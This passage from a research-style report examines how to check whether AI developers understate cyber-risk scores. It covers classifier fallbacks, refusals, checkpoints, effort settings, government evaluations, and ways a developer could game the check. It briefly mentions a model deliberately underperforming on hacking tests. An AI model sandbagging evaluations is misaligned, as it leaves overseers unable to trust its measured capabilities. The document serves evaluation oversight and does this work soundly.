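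Testers could therefore count only the tasks that Fable 5 did alone, let Opus do the tasks it refused, or count refusals as failures. The table gives results for Fable 5 and its September successor, Fable 5.1. Most come from Artificial Analysis (2026), Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) and *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026), and Sun, Han and colleagues' *Agents' Last Exam* (2026), a benchmark of long professional tasks. Fable 5's scores with refusals counted as failures, and its refusal rate on Agents' Last Exam, come from *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in the newsletter The Batch.

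| Model and test | Tasks flagged | Score with Opus filling in | Score with refusals as failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, Intelligence Index | About 8% | 64.9 | – |
| Fable 5, Humanity's Last Exam | 9% | 53% | – |
| Fable 5, GPQA Diamond | About 41% (estimated below) | 93.18% | 55.56% |
| Fable 5, Vals Index | – | 75.15% | 74.92% |
| Fable 5, Agents' Last Exam | About 35% | 22.0% | – |
| Fable 5.1, Terminal-Bench 2.1 | 8.6% | 85.02% | 79.03% |
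| Fable 5.1, SRE Bench | 74.4% | 22.90% | 10.69% |

On GPQA Diamond, Opus correctly answered about 38% of the questions in Fable's place, which accounts for the difference between the two scores. Opus alone gets 92.42% on the test, according to Vals AI's *Claude Opus 4.8* (2026), so it probably answered about 41% of the questions, right or wrong. The 93.18% is a joint score, but it is a fair estimate of Fable's ability because the two models do about equally well on this test. The 55.56% mostly measures the effect of the filters. With a slope α of 0.1, the drop from 93.18% to 55.56% equals 24 index points, which would lower the expected cyber score by 48 percentage points if GPQA were the only predictor.

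The overall Vals Index barely changed, presumably because few of its tasks trigger the classifiers. The share of tasks that fall back to Opus varies a lot between tests. Artificial Analysis (2026) recorded fallbacks on only 2% of tasks in GDPval-AA, a test of office work. On ProgramBench, a programming test, the rate was 100%, so a Fable 5 score with fallback would measure only Opus.

Using Opus's answers where Fable 5 gives none usually distorts a predictor only slightly. Fable 5 beat Opus by just over 7 points on Humanity's Last Exam. If it would have led by a similar margin on the 9% of questions it didn't answer, the fallbacks lowered its score by about 0.7 points, or 0.3 points on the index.

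The figures for Agents' Last Exam are harder to interpret. Fable 5 passed 22.8% of the tasks it did alone, and the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks where Opus took over, but the tasks Opus took over may have been harder. The figures are also slightly inconsistent. If Opus had taken over on 35% of tasks, the combined pass rate would be 21.0%, whereas the published 22.0% implies that it took over on about 15%. Sun and colleagues' results table lists the 22.0% under Fable 5's name without separating out Opus's share. Their testers ran the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, which records a switch to Opus in a separate log entry rather than in the answer, so a careless tester could miss it.

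### Private questions and data retention

ARC Prize, a nonprofit that independently tests models on abstract puzzles, declined to run its verified tests on Fable 5 because of Anthropic's data retention terms, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*. To keep models from being trained on its unpublished questions, ARC Prize sends them only to companies that agree to keep nothing. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required the company to keep prompts and answers for 30 days for Mythos-class models, including Fable 5.

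The gap has since partly closed. ARC Prize's *Results* lists Fable 5 at 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1 and 89.2% on ARC-AGI-2, but gives it no score on the newer ARC-AGI-3. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reports that OpenAI began testing a way to detect misuse without keeping customers' data in August. Willing's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (2026) reports that Anthropic followed in September by letting eligible customers use Fable 5.1 with zero data retention until it finishes a system that stores monitoring data in the customer's own cloud.

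The filters have remained a problem. Vals AI still found frequent refusals on tasks close to biology and cybersecurity when it tested Fable 5.1.

### When the filters change but the name doesn't

Anthropic withdrew Fable 5 soon after launch and later re-released it under the same name with a new cyber classifier. Mercor's *Fable 5 is back. Here's what changed* reports that the re-released model scored 54.8% on APEX-SWE, a software engineering benchmark, about 10 points lower than in June. Nearly all of the loss came from tasks on diagnosing faults in running software, where the score fell from 69.67% to 50.33%. On APEX-Agents, which covers professional services, the score went from 43.6% to 43.3%. If APEX-SWE were the only predictor, the new classifier would lower the expected cyber score by about 9 percentage points.

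Testers can notice a refusal or a fallback, but at launch Fable 5 also had safeguards against frontier AI development that users couldn't see. The original system card, as thezvi quotes it in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, describes altering prompts or adjusting the model's internal workings to make it less effective at that work. Anthropic expected this to affect about 0.03% of traffic and replaced it with a visible fallback within 48 hours. Scores on a benchmark of AI research tasks run before the change could have been too low without any sign of it in the logs.

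### Filters can hide a low risk score or raise a false flag

Suppose a model's true index is 165, which gives an expected cyber score of 70%, but its developer reports 55%. The residual is −15, and the check flags the model. Now suppose an outsider measures the index on 15 benchmarks with the filters on and counts refusals as failures. If two of the benchmarks fall as far as GPQA Diamond did, the index drops by about 3 points and the expected score by about 6. The residual rises to about −9, and the model passes. The outsider's figures are independent and accurate, but using them makes the check miss the understated risk score.

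Allowing fallback to Opus 4.8 limits this error. Opus 4.8 scores about 6 points below Mythos 5 on the AECI, Anthropic's own index. Even if Opus answered every question, the expected cyber score would fall by only about 12 percentage points. With fallbacks on 8% of tasks, the error would be closer to 1 percentage point.

The opposite error occurs when the risk score comes from the filtered model and the predictor from the unfiltered one. On CyScenarioBench, a test of complete simulated attacks, Epoch AI lists Mythos 5 at 36.7% and Opus 4.8 at 16.6%. Anthropic found that its classifiers fired consistently on cyber tests, which made Fable 5 perform almost exactly like Opus. Running CyScenarioBench on Fable 5 with fallback would therefore give a score about 20 percentage points below Mythos 5's. A check would then raise a flag even though nobody had misreported anything.

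Anthropic avoided this by publishing cyber scores for Mythos 5 with safeguards off. The filtered score is still useful for judging how much the public product could help an attacker, but the check requires the underlying model's score, and the scores used to predict it must also be measured without filters. Some government testers, such as the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), have had access to models without these filters, but public leaderboards usually haven't.

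A checker without such access can use benchmarks that rarely trigger the classifiers, or drop the flagged questions for every model in the calibration set. Dropping them only for the new model would give it a different test from the others, which may be easier or harder.

### Early and final checkpoints

Developers also change a model while testing it. Epoch attributes some doubts about Claude Mythos Preview's cyber skills to tests of an early checkpoint, which was much weaker than the version that partners received in April. Many of the benchmarks first used to compare the model with GPT-5.5 were also too easy to show the April version's full lead.

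The early version was about level with GPT-5.5, which on Epoch's estimates was 4 months of progress behind the April version. That gap is roughly 5 index points, or 9 percentage points in the example. If a checker combined the early version's cyber score with the April version's general scores, the residual would be about 9 points too low. The checker still wouldn't have flagged Mythos Preview, whose cyber skills were well above what its general ability would suggest, but could easily flag a model slightly below the trend.

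If general ability improved as much between the two versions, using the early version's general scores with the April version's cyber score would make the residual about 9 points too high. This is a danger when outsiders get early access, as METR did when it tested a pre-release snapshot of Mythos 5. If a checker used general scores from such a snapshot to predict the final model's risk score, the prediction would be too low and an understated score could pass the check.

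A single system card can report results from different versions of a model. Anthropic ran its automated tests on known biological weapons with an earlier version of Mythos 5 trained without the usual refusals, but used the final version for those on novel weapons. It expected the two versions to have similar dangerous capabilities, but had not compared them directly. A checker should therefore match each risk score to the version tested.

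### Effort, token budgets and repeated attempts

The same checkpoint can get different scores depending on how long it is allowed to work. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) ran Fable 5.1 at its five effort settings. From the lowest setting to the highest, token use rose from 13.1 million to 143.7 million and the model's Intelligence Index score rose from 58 to 66. The model led the index at the highest setting, but at the lowest it scored below Opus 5, the older Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Grok 4.6 at the settings listed for them.

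Outside testers often have less time and money than the developer, which tends to make their benchmark scores too low. ARC Prize spends at most $10,000 on a run. Its *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window limited ARC-AGI-3 to the High setting, while the other two tests also ran at Max. On ARC-AGI-2, the score rose from 88.3% at High to 90.4% at Max.

Less obvious settings may affect scores more. ARC Prize measured GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.78% on ARC-AGI-3, below Opus 5's 30.16%. OpenAI claims that its model beats Opus 5 when run with OpenAI's latest API and two additional settings, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepts different settings for different companies' models if the settings are available to all API users and testers clearly report them and the cost.

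If the risk score comes from a lower-effort run than the predictor does, the checker should describe any flag as a sign of weak elicitation, not as evidence of a false score.

Scores also depend on how many attempts a model gets. In Epoch's cyber data, OpenAI's simulated networks allow 16 attempts and Anthropic's SCONE-Bench allows eight, while most other tests allow one. A model with a 20% chance of success on each independent attempt would score 20% with one attempt, 83% with eight and 97% with 16. This is a problem when the developer changes the number of attempts between models. If every model gets the same number on a given test, it does no harm, because the fit treats the test as easier.

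### Models that few people can use

It is hard to find a predictor for a model with restricted access, such as Mythos 5. *Behold Mythos!*, The Batch's article on the release, noted that no independent evaluations were available at the time. METR and UK AISI had tested the model with Anthropic's permission, but METR used only 38 difficult software tasks, which could not establish an upper limit on the model's abilities. Tests like these can inform a developer's decision, but they don't give the public a general index.

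Outsiders could test Fable 5 as a substitute because it had the same underlying model. Mythos Preview had no public counterpart like this, and neither does a model that a company uses only internally. When the developer decides whether such a model is safe to use, any general scores come from the developer or from testers it invited.

Outside testers with pre-release access may not publish their scores in time. Artificial Analysis tested Fable 5 before launch but published the results on launch day. When ARC Prize tests an unreleased model, it allows itself up to 30 days after public release to publish the results. Late scores can still be used to check whether a risk score was understated and to improve the calibration set for the next model.

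### What to record with each score

Scores for the same model and settings may still differ if the test environment has changed. In June 2026, Anthropic found a fault in one of its AI research tests, in which a model tries to make a small language model train faster. Earlier runs had used whatever type of processor was available, which changed the result. With the hardware held constant, Mythos Preview's speed-up rose from the published 42.42 times to 60.81 times, and Mythos 5 achieved 69.61 times. Mythos 5's result is 64% better than the old figure for Mythos Preview but only 14% better than the corrected one, so a calibration set built from the published scores would have greatly overstated Mythos 5's progress.

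A usable comparison needs the following record for both the predictor and the risk score.

| Item | What the tester should record |
|---|---|
| Model identifier | The exact API name, and any other model that answered some of the questions |
| Checkpoint | The saved version, and whether it had the usual training to refuse harmful requests |
| Safeguard state | Filters on or off, the share of tasks flagged, and how the tester scored refusals |
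| Effort setting | Reasoning level, token budget and number of attempts |
| Harness | Scaffold, tools, hardware and benchmark version |
| Date | When the test ran, as well as when the model came out |

If the records differ, the checker can rerun the predictor with matching settings or estimate the effect of the difference and widen the cutoff. If neither is possible, the result is inconclusive, whether or not the residual is flagged. For Mythos 5's cyber scores, the closest public match would be Fable 5's results from before the re-release, on benchmarks that rarely triggered its classifiers and at the effort level Anthropic used for the cyber tests.

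## Can government testing supply independent inputs?

Government testers get some models without filters, and they can also judge a model's general ability very differently from its developer. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose, its V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download, looked about as capable as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI (2026) tested V4 Pro in April and found it similar to GPT-5, which was eight months old.

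### How CAISI measured DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't select them based on the results. It ran nine benchmarks covering cyber, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two were held out. One was the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2 puzzles, which a few outside parties may have seen. The other was PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test of rewriting command-line programs in another programming language.

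Every model used the same simple scaffold on the agent tests. The budget was 1 million weighted tokens for PortBench and for CTF-Archive-Diamond, a set of 285 hacking exercises, and 500,000 for SWE-bench Verified. Output tokens count in full toward these budgets, and input tokens count at a discount. CAISI ran V4 Pro on its own cloud servers with DeepSeek's recommended settings, and reproduced the company's GPQA Diamond score to rule out errors in its setup. That score was therefore genuine, and the disagreement came mainly from the choice of tests.

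CAISI combined the results using a simple form of IRT. It used the same S-shaped curve as the ECI, but fitted it to individual tasks instead of whole benchmarks and gave every task the same slope. Each of the five subjects has equal weight, so the three mathematics tests together count as much as the single cyber test.

CAISI reports capability on a scale like chess ratings, where a 400-point lead means ten times the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, with a 95% interval of plus or minus 28 points, and Opus 4.6 scored 999. If V4 Pro has a 50% chance of solving a task, Opus 4.6 should have about a 76% chance.

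Most of that gap comes from three tests. V4 Pro scored 44% to Opus 4.6's 60% on PortBench, 46% to 63% on ARC-AGI-2, and 32% to 46% on CTF-Archive-Diamond. It beat Opus on all three mathematics tests and one of the two science tests, and trailed it by 1 point on GPQA Diamond and 5 on SWE-bench Verified. CAISI's scores are consistent with two explanations. DeepSeek may have tuned the model to popular benchmarks, or the model may be weaker at the kinds of work involved in the three tests where it trailed most.

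### How the gap changes the expected cyber score

The two estimates of V4 Pro's position are six months apart. The general frontier advances 14 index points a year, so the gap is worth 7 points, which in the earlier example changes the expected cyber score by 14 percentage points. A model with a true index of 160 should score 60%. If its developer's choice of benchmarks raises its estimated index to 167, the expected score becomes 74%, and the check flags the model's genuine score of 60%.

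CAISI's own figures lead to a similar result. A straight line fitted to the three American models' CTF-Archive-Diamond scores against their ratings in its table predicts a score of 34% at V4 Pro's rating of 800 and 49% at Opus 4.6's rating of 999. V4 Pro scored 32%, which is 2 points below the first figure and 17 below the second. Three models are far too few for a real check, but the flag here would clearly have come from flattering general scores.

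### GLM-5.2, with both sides from one tester

CAISI, an outside body, measured both general and cyber ability in its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (July 2026). Z.ai, the model's Chinese developer, had reported no cyber results, so there was no developer risk score to check. CAISI found GLM-5.2's overall capability similar to that of GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, and its cyber capability similar to that of Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. The two months between those releases represent about 2 index points of progress, which would make the residual about +5 percentage points in the earlier example.

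CAISI tested the American models' capabilities with system-level safeguards disabled, so filters didn't lower their scores. The refusals trained into the models were still active. GLM-5.2 ran without added filters, as it would for anyone who downloaded it, and never refused on ten exploit-writing tasks CAISI used to test its safeguards.

The scores in the May and July reports are enough for a small consistency check of their own. PortBench makes a good predictor because it is held out and the models' scores are well spread. GPQA Diamond would be useless here. GLM-5.2, Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview all scored between 90% and 93% on it, while their scores on CTF-Archive-Diamond ranged from 39% to 66%. The best straight line through the five American models is

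expected cyber score = 0.96 × PortBench score − 9

| Model | PortBench (%) | CTF-Archive-Diamond (%) | Expected (%) | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 41 | 32 | 30 | +2 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 60 | 46 | 49 | −3 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 60.7 | 48.4 | 49 | −1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 78.0 | 70.5 | 66 | +4 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 80.1 | 65.6 | 68 | −2 |
| GLM-5.2 (not used to fit the line) | 41.7 | 39.3 | 31 | +8 |

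GLM-5.2's hacking score is 8 points higher than its programming score predicts. That gap is unremarkable, because the prediction line is fitted to only five models and the 95% range for a new model extends about 15 points either way.

Z.ai had placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. A checker who believed this and used Opus 4.8's PortBench score would have expected GLM-5.2 to score 49% on the cyber test. That would have put the model at −10, on the edge of being flagged.

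Even CAISI needed help with settings from the developer, Z.ai, whose prompt it used for the mathematics tests. Scores were 5–10% lower without that prompt.

### When the index already contains the cyber tests

Like the unmodified ECI, CAISI's overall index overlaps with the cyber scores that a checker would want to predict. In the V4 Pro evaluation, cyber made up a fifth of the index. Suppose a model's cyber ability is s index points below its ability in the other four subjects. Including the cyber tests lowers the overall index by roughly 0.2s, which lowers the expected cyber score too. With b again as the percentage points of cyber score per index point, the residual is

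r = −bs + 0.2bs = −0.8bs

With b at 2 and s at 6, the residual should be −12 but comes out at −9.6, so the model passes.

In July, CAISI fitted a separate index for cyber ability but apparently kept cyber tests in the overall one. The report counts 15 benchmarks in the overall index, and those it describes total 15 only if the four cyber tests are included. The index no longer covered abstract reasoning, which left four subjects. If these again had equal weight, cyber made up a quarter of the index, and the residual in this example would be −9.

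The overlap does no harm if only the developer's cyber score is wrong. If a developer reports a score 15 points too low and CAISI measures the model's cyber ability correctly, the index is unaffected and the residual is still −15. But the overlap partly hides anything that lowers the cyber scores both testers measure, such as a model deliberately underperforming on every hacking test.

It can also make the line look more accurate than it is. When the index includes the score being predicted, a lucky run raises both, so the earlier models scatter less around the line. A cutoff based on that scatter will be too strict for a score that the developer measured in a separate run. Refitting the index without its cyber tests, or using a predictor such as PortBench, solves both problems.

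### Scores that the fitted model filled in

CAISI imputed V4 Pro's 32% score on CTF-Archive-Diamond, meaning that it ran only part of the test and used the IRT fit to estimate the full score. For each missing task, such a fit gives a probability of success based on the task's difficulty and the model's estimated capability.

If the capability estimate draws on mathematics and science as well as hacking, the imputed part of the score is a prediction from general ability, so it will tend to match another such prediction. Suppose a model would score 15 percentage points below the score predicted from its general ability if it were tested on every task, but the tester ran only half the tasks and imputed the rest mainly from that ability. The shortfall would then look like about 7.5 points.

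An estimate from only the cyber tasks avoids this bias, but it is noisier than a full test. At a score of 32%, the standard error is about 2.8 points with all 285 tasks and 6.6 points with 50. A checker should use only the tasks that the model attempted and compare every other model on the same tasks. The small residual calculated above for V4 Pro therefore deserves little weight.

A similar problem arose with Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, in UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). The two institutes ran only a few cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They based its place on the cyber index on ExploitBench alone, which has 41 tasks on writing exploits for flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, so they gave it a wider interval. GLM-5.2 scored 24% on ExploitBench in the joint assessment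 but 21.4% in CAISI's report two weeks earlier, so a checker should take all the scores on a test from the same report.

### What UK AISI's results can supply

UK AISI publishes two kinds of cyber results, some of which already feed into Epoch's Cyber ECI. Its narrow tasks test single skills, such as finding a flaw or breaking a cipher, at four levels from technical non-expert to expert. Its cyber ranges are simulated networks that a model must attack from start to finish. One range, "The Last Ones", involves a 32-step attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

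UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that GLM-5.2 did about as well as Opus 4.6 on the narrow tasks, which agrees with CAISI's result. On the cyber range "The Last Ones", it got only as far as Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. If GLM-5.2's general ability matches a December model's, its residual in the earlier example would be about +5 using the narrow tasks and −2 using the range. Neither residual is close to being flagged, but the sign depends on which cyber test is used.

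These results are most useful as risk scores for the calibration set. UK AISI has tracked cyber ability since 2023 and uses a fixed subset of 70 narrow tasks to compare new models with old ones. Each model gets five attempts per task and 2.5 million tokens per attempt. When UK AISI allowed 50 million tokens per task on its full set of 96 tasks, the open models still matched the same closed ones.

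An outsider could fit a line relating UK AISI's cyber scores to an index without cyber tests, such as a refitted ECI. These scores would replace the earlier risk scores that developers measured themselves, removing the shared understatement that independent predictors alone can't correct. They can't serve as general predictors because they cover only cyber, and UK AISI warns against drawing conclusions about other abilities from them. It also thinks its setup slightly underestimates the open models, because it made no special effort to get their best performance.

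Average scores on the ranges can understate the risk, because an attacker could run a model repeatedly and would need only one success. Kimi K3 reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average, compared with 28.5 for the leading American models, but it completed the whole attack in one of its ten attempts.

### When a government score should replace the developer's

Predicting a risk score makes sense when nobody outside the company has measured it. If a government has run the same dangerous-capability test on the same version of the model, the checker should compare the government's score directly with the company's.

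Suppose the developer reports 45% on a 285-task test and the government gets 60%. Each score has a standard error of about 2.9 points, so the 15-point difference is about 3.7 times its standard error, and more if both used the same tasks. A score 15 points below a trend line with a scatter of 6 points is only 2.5 standard deviations away. The direct comparison also doesn't depend on the calibration set.

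The higher of two valid scores is usually the better guide to how dangerous a model is, because small budgets, refusals and poor scaffolds all make a model look weaker than it is. Leaked answers and loopholes in the test are the main exceptions, since they inflate scores, but a tester can look for them in the logs. A government score isn't automatically better. For example, CAISI's budget of 1 million weighted tokens is small compared with the 50 million tokens at which McFadyen and colleagues found that models were still improving on hacking exercises.

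If the developer and the government used different cyber tests, the government's result is best used to predict the developer's. It is closer in subject to the developer's test than a mathematics score is, so it should leave less scatter around the fitted line.

Biological risk is much harder to check this way. CAISI tested GLM-5.2 on sensitive biology questions, but it measured only whether the model answered and in how much detail, not whether the answers were right. The results therefore measure the model's safeguards and can't be used as a measure of its biological capability.

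### Many tests, few public reports

CAISI can test unreleased American models only if their developers agree. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May, joining Anthropic and OpenAI. By then CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on versions that developers supplied with reduced safeguards.

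Very few government test results are public. The evaluations CAISI has published since it got that name in June 2025 are mostly of Chinese models from DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, with American models included for comparison. The comparison rows may be the most useful part for someone checking a developer's risk scores, because they contain independent scores for Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 without filters.

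In June, administration officials told CAISI to pause its public reports, according to Gizmodo's *White House Defangs AI-Testing Unit at the Worst Possible Time*, which summarises Wall Street Journal reporting. The GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 assessments still appeared in July. By November the center had been renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) and had no permanent leader. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026) reports that the center had stopped publishing its research and that officials had asked it to report informally to the White House. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

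The center has not stopped publishing entirely. The publications page of NIST, the standards agency that houses it, lists an item on GLM-5.3, the model Z.ai released in mid-August, and draft guidance on measuring how much AI helps people do dangerous tasks. Other governments may fill part of the gap. Japan's AI Safety Institute published an evaluation of GLM-5.3 on October 30 and found that its ability to write attack code was more than double that of the previous model, according to 日本時事新聞's report *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

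### The government's own interest

CAISSI, a center at NIST, is independent of the developers but not of American policy. Its tasks include assessing "adversary" systems and ensuring American dominance of international standards, according to NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*. In the June *CAISI Letter* (Office of Senator Budd, 2026), the senator asked the White House to let the center keep publishing and praised its work for helping American businesses avoid unsafe Chinese platforms.

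A tester with this interest might choose benchmarks on which Chinese models do badly, which would lower the models' expected cyber scores and make the check more lenient towards Chinese developers. There is no sign that CAISI did this deliberately. It reproduced DeepSeek's and Z.ai's own scores on the benchmarks it reran to check them. It also did not dismiss GLM-5.2's cyber ability, and its finding matches UK AISI's result on narrow tasks. Fixing the suite in advance prevents testers from selecting benchmarks by their results, but it doesn't make the original choice neutral.

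### A secret testing framework

A presidential order of June 2 asked several agencies to build a classified process for measuring AI models' cyber abilities. It also called for a voluntary framework under which companies would give the government access to their models up to 30 days before release. The director of the National Security Agency decides when to share assessments with developers and researchers, according to Senator Budd's office.

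The administration has not published the framework. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports that it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, without clearly defining either term. Officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close as possible to the ones they will release. That would reduce the problem of mismatched checkpoints, but outsiders won't benefit if the scores stay classified.

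Allen (2026) explains in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* that the nonprofit Protect Democracy sued for records of the framework. The two sides reached an agreement in September, but the administration later declined to hand over key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

Participation may also be less voluntary than the framework's name suggests. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026) points out that the government used export controls to force Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models off the market ten days after the order. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. If a high cyber score can delay a release, developers have a reason to look weak in the government's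 tests too. They could, for example, supply a version that refuses more tasks. Government testers therefore need to control the settings themselves and check the logs for refusals.

### Would the new laws produce usable scores?

The new state laws will probably do more to improve the record behind developers' risk scores than to supply independent predictors. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and, with each new frontier model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. But the developer still chooses the tests and can run them itself. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has similar requirements for safety frameworks and incident reports. Neither law sets a common list of general benchmarks for an outside body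 to run.

Illinois's SB 315 goes further by requiring annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor with access to a company's records could find out which benchmarks the company ran but didn't publish, and whether it used the same token budget for its general and cyber tests. This information would be valuable for a consistency check even if the auditor never tested a model. But an annual audit would often come too late for a particular release.

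The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closest to supplying both the general scores and the risk scores that a consistency check needs. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each model that could pose systemic risks, and to involve independent outside evaluators, with some exceptions. The AI Office could ask for both kinds of score from the same checkpoint, with the settings used for each, and run the check itself. But the public couldn't repeat it, because companies have to publish only summaries of their reports, and only where these are needed to deal with the risks.

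## How could a developer game a check it knows about?

A developer can make most of the errors described so far in good faith. But a developer that knows how the check works could also choose what to report in order to pass, either by lying or without breaking any rule. The developers in these examples are invented, so the numbers show incentives, not any company's conduct.

### The incentive to game, in numbers

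*Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) starts from the finding that children from homes with many books tend to do better at school. If a school used the number of books to choose its pupils, parents could fill the attic with books nobody reads, and the number would stop predicting how well children do at school. This is an example of Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target.

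Hardt and colleagues treat the problem as a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule for accepting or rejecting applicants. Contestant sees the rule and can then change what it submits. Changes take resources, so Contestant makes them only if acceptance is worth more than the resources used. Jury chooses its rule knowing this.

In the earlier cyber example, the expected risk score rises by 2 percentage points per index point, and the check flags residuals below −10. Suppose that avoiding a flag is worth as much to a developer as the sales it would lose by looking 3 index points weaker. It will then lower its index by up to 3 points if that avoids a flag, which raises its residual by up to 6 percentage points. For simple costs like this one, the solution is to raise the cutoff by the same amount, to −4. A developer with an original residual of −15 can raise it only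 to −9, which is still below the new cutoff.

But an honest developer at −8 now has to misreport its own index by 2 points to pass. *The Role of Randomness and Noise in Strategic Classification* (2020) calls this extra effort by people who already deserved to pass the "cost of strategy". With the same honest scatter as before, moving the cutoff to −4 would raise the share of honest scores that get flagged from about 5% to 25%. Making misreporting harder or more expensive is better than moving the cutoff.

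The checker would also have to know how much a developer gains by avoiding a flag, which depends on what happens after one. At present, very little may happen. Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* examined 179 findings of significant risk by outside evaluators. For 154 of them, or 86%, the company had not publicly documented a specific and proportionate response, though it may have fixed some problems without saying so. A developer has little reason to game a check that nobody acts on. If a government required developers to pass the check before releasing a model, they would have a much stronger reason to game it, and the check's past record would be a poor guide to how well it would work.

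### Understating general ability

As in the earlier example, a developer can hide a risk score that is 15 points too low by taking 2.5 points off its index. If the model is on sale, the developer loses about two months' lead in every published comparison with its rivals, and outsiders can detect the discrepancy by buying access and measuring the model themselves.

Withholding results is harder to notice than understating them, and a developer may have an innocent reason for withholding them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's internal measurements would show competitors more clearly where the company stands.

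Neither deterrent applies to a model that the developer uses only internally, because it has no customers to disappoint and outsiders can't buy access to it. According to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), the data Anthropic released in December covered three unreleased models, from August, September and November. The November model scored well above Claude Fable 5.2, the company's strongest released model. Anthropic evidently didn't hide that lead, but the public can't check its figures. If nothing deters a developer from lowering a model's index score, it can lower the score as far as it needs to, and no choice of cutoff will catch it.

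These models matter for safety even if they never go on sale. Apollo Research argues that some of the most severe risks of losing control of AI may arise during internal use, often long before release.

Pretraining loss is one of the few general measures that developers have published for internal models, but it is easier to game than a benchmark score. 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026) reports Kaplan's argument that changes to training can make the loss look worse at almost no cost, without weakening the model. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give a deliberately absurd example. Perplexity, another way of expressing the loss, is

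perplexity = exp(−average of ln p)

where p is the probability the model gave to each piece of text that actually came next. A model that never wrote the letter Z could still be extremely capable. But it would give a probability of zero to any text containing a Z, and its perplexity would be infinite.

Larsen and colleagues expect auditors to notice anything so blatant but warn that subtler cases may be hard to classify. A developer might have good reasons to change how it divides text into tokens, or to train the model to do something other than predict the next token. They suggest that auditors read the training code and data, and possibly train the model a little further to see whether hidden ability emerges.

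Auditors of an internal model could also check whether the developer keeps different figures from the ones it reports. A developer needs accurate measurements for its own research, so if it reports false ones, the true ones probably still exist inside the company. Anthropic plans to let embedded outside evaluators monitor its key metrics, which would give them a chance to compare the internal and reported figures. If a developer publishes figures for an internal model with a date and a checkpoint, and later releases the model, anyone can test it and compare the results.

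### Fitting the check twice

For a model on sale, the best way to counter understated general scores is to run the whole check twice. The checker fits one line using developer-reported index values for every model in the calibration set, and another using independent values for the same models.

Suppose both fits produce the line from the cyber example. The developer's general scores put its new model at 155, which predicts a risk score of 50%. Independent tests put it at 160, which predicts 60%.

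| Reported risk score | Residual with the developer's index | Residual with the independent index | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 58% | +8 | −2 | Passes both, but the general scores need explaining |
| 45% | −5 | −15 | Passes on the developer's figures only |
| 35% | −15 | −25 | Flagged by both |

The two residuals differ by 10 points in every row. That difference depends only on the general scores, so the developer can't shrink it by changing its risk score. The checker can calculate it before the developer publishes a risk score.

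Whether a difference of 10 points is suspicious depends on how closely the two indexes usually agree. If their differences across earlier models averaged zero, with a standard deviation of 2 index points, a gap of 5 index points would arise by chance only about 1% of the time.

Here the outsider's score is higher than the developer's. Small token budgets, poor scaffolds and filters can't explain that gap, because they usually make an outsider's score too low. The gap is also the opposite of what a developer's marketing department would want. The developer may have tested an earlier checkpoint or used a weak setup, and the checker should ask about both before suspecting it of gaming. If the developer's index had been higher, filters or ordinary inflation would be more likely explanations.

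An outsider who can't afford to rerun every benchmark can rerun a random sample. If a developer lowers a 20-benchmark index by 2.5 points by understating its results on five benchmarks, the model must look 10 index points weaker than it is on those five. With a slope α of 0.1, the developer would have to report 27% where the true score is 50%. A random sample of four benchmarks would include at least one of the five false scores 72% of the time, and a sample of eight would do so 95% of the time.

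The developer could instead spread the same reduction over all 20 benchmarks, reporting 44% where the true score is 50%. A 6-point gap on one benchmark could easily come from a difference in harness, but six or seven such gaps in the same direction would be much harder to explain that way.

Running the check twice still doesn't correct earlier risk scores that are too low, since both lines depend on them.

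### Choosing which benchmarks count

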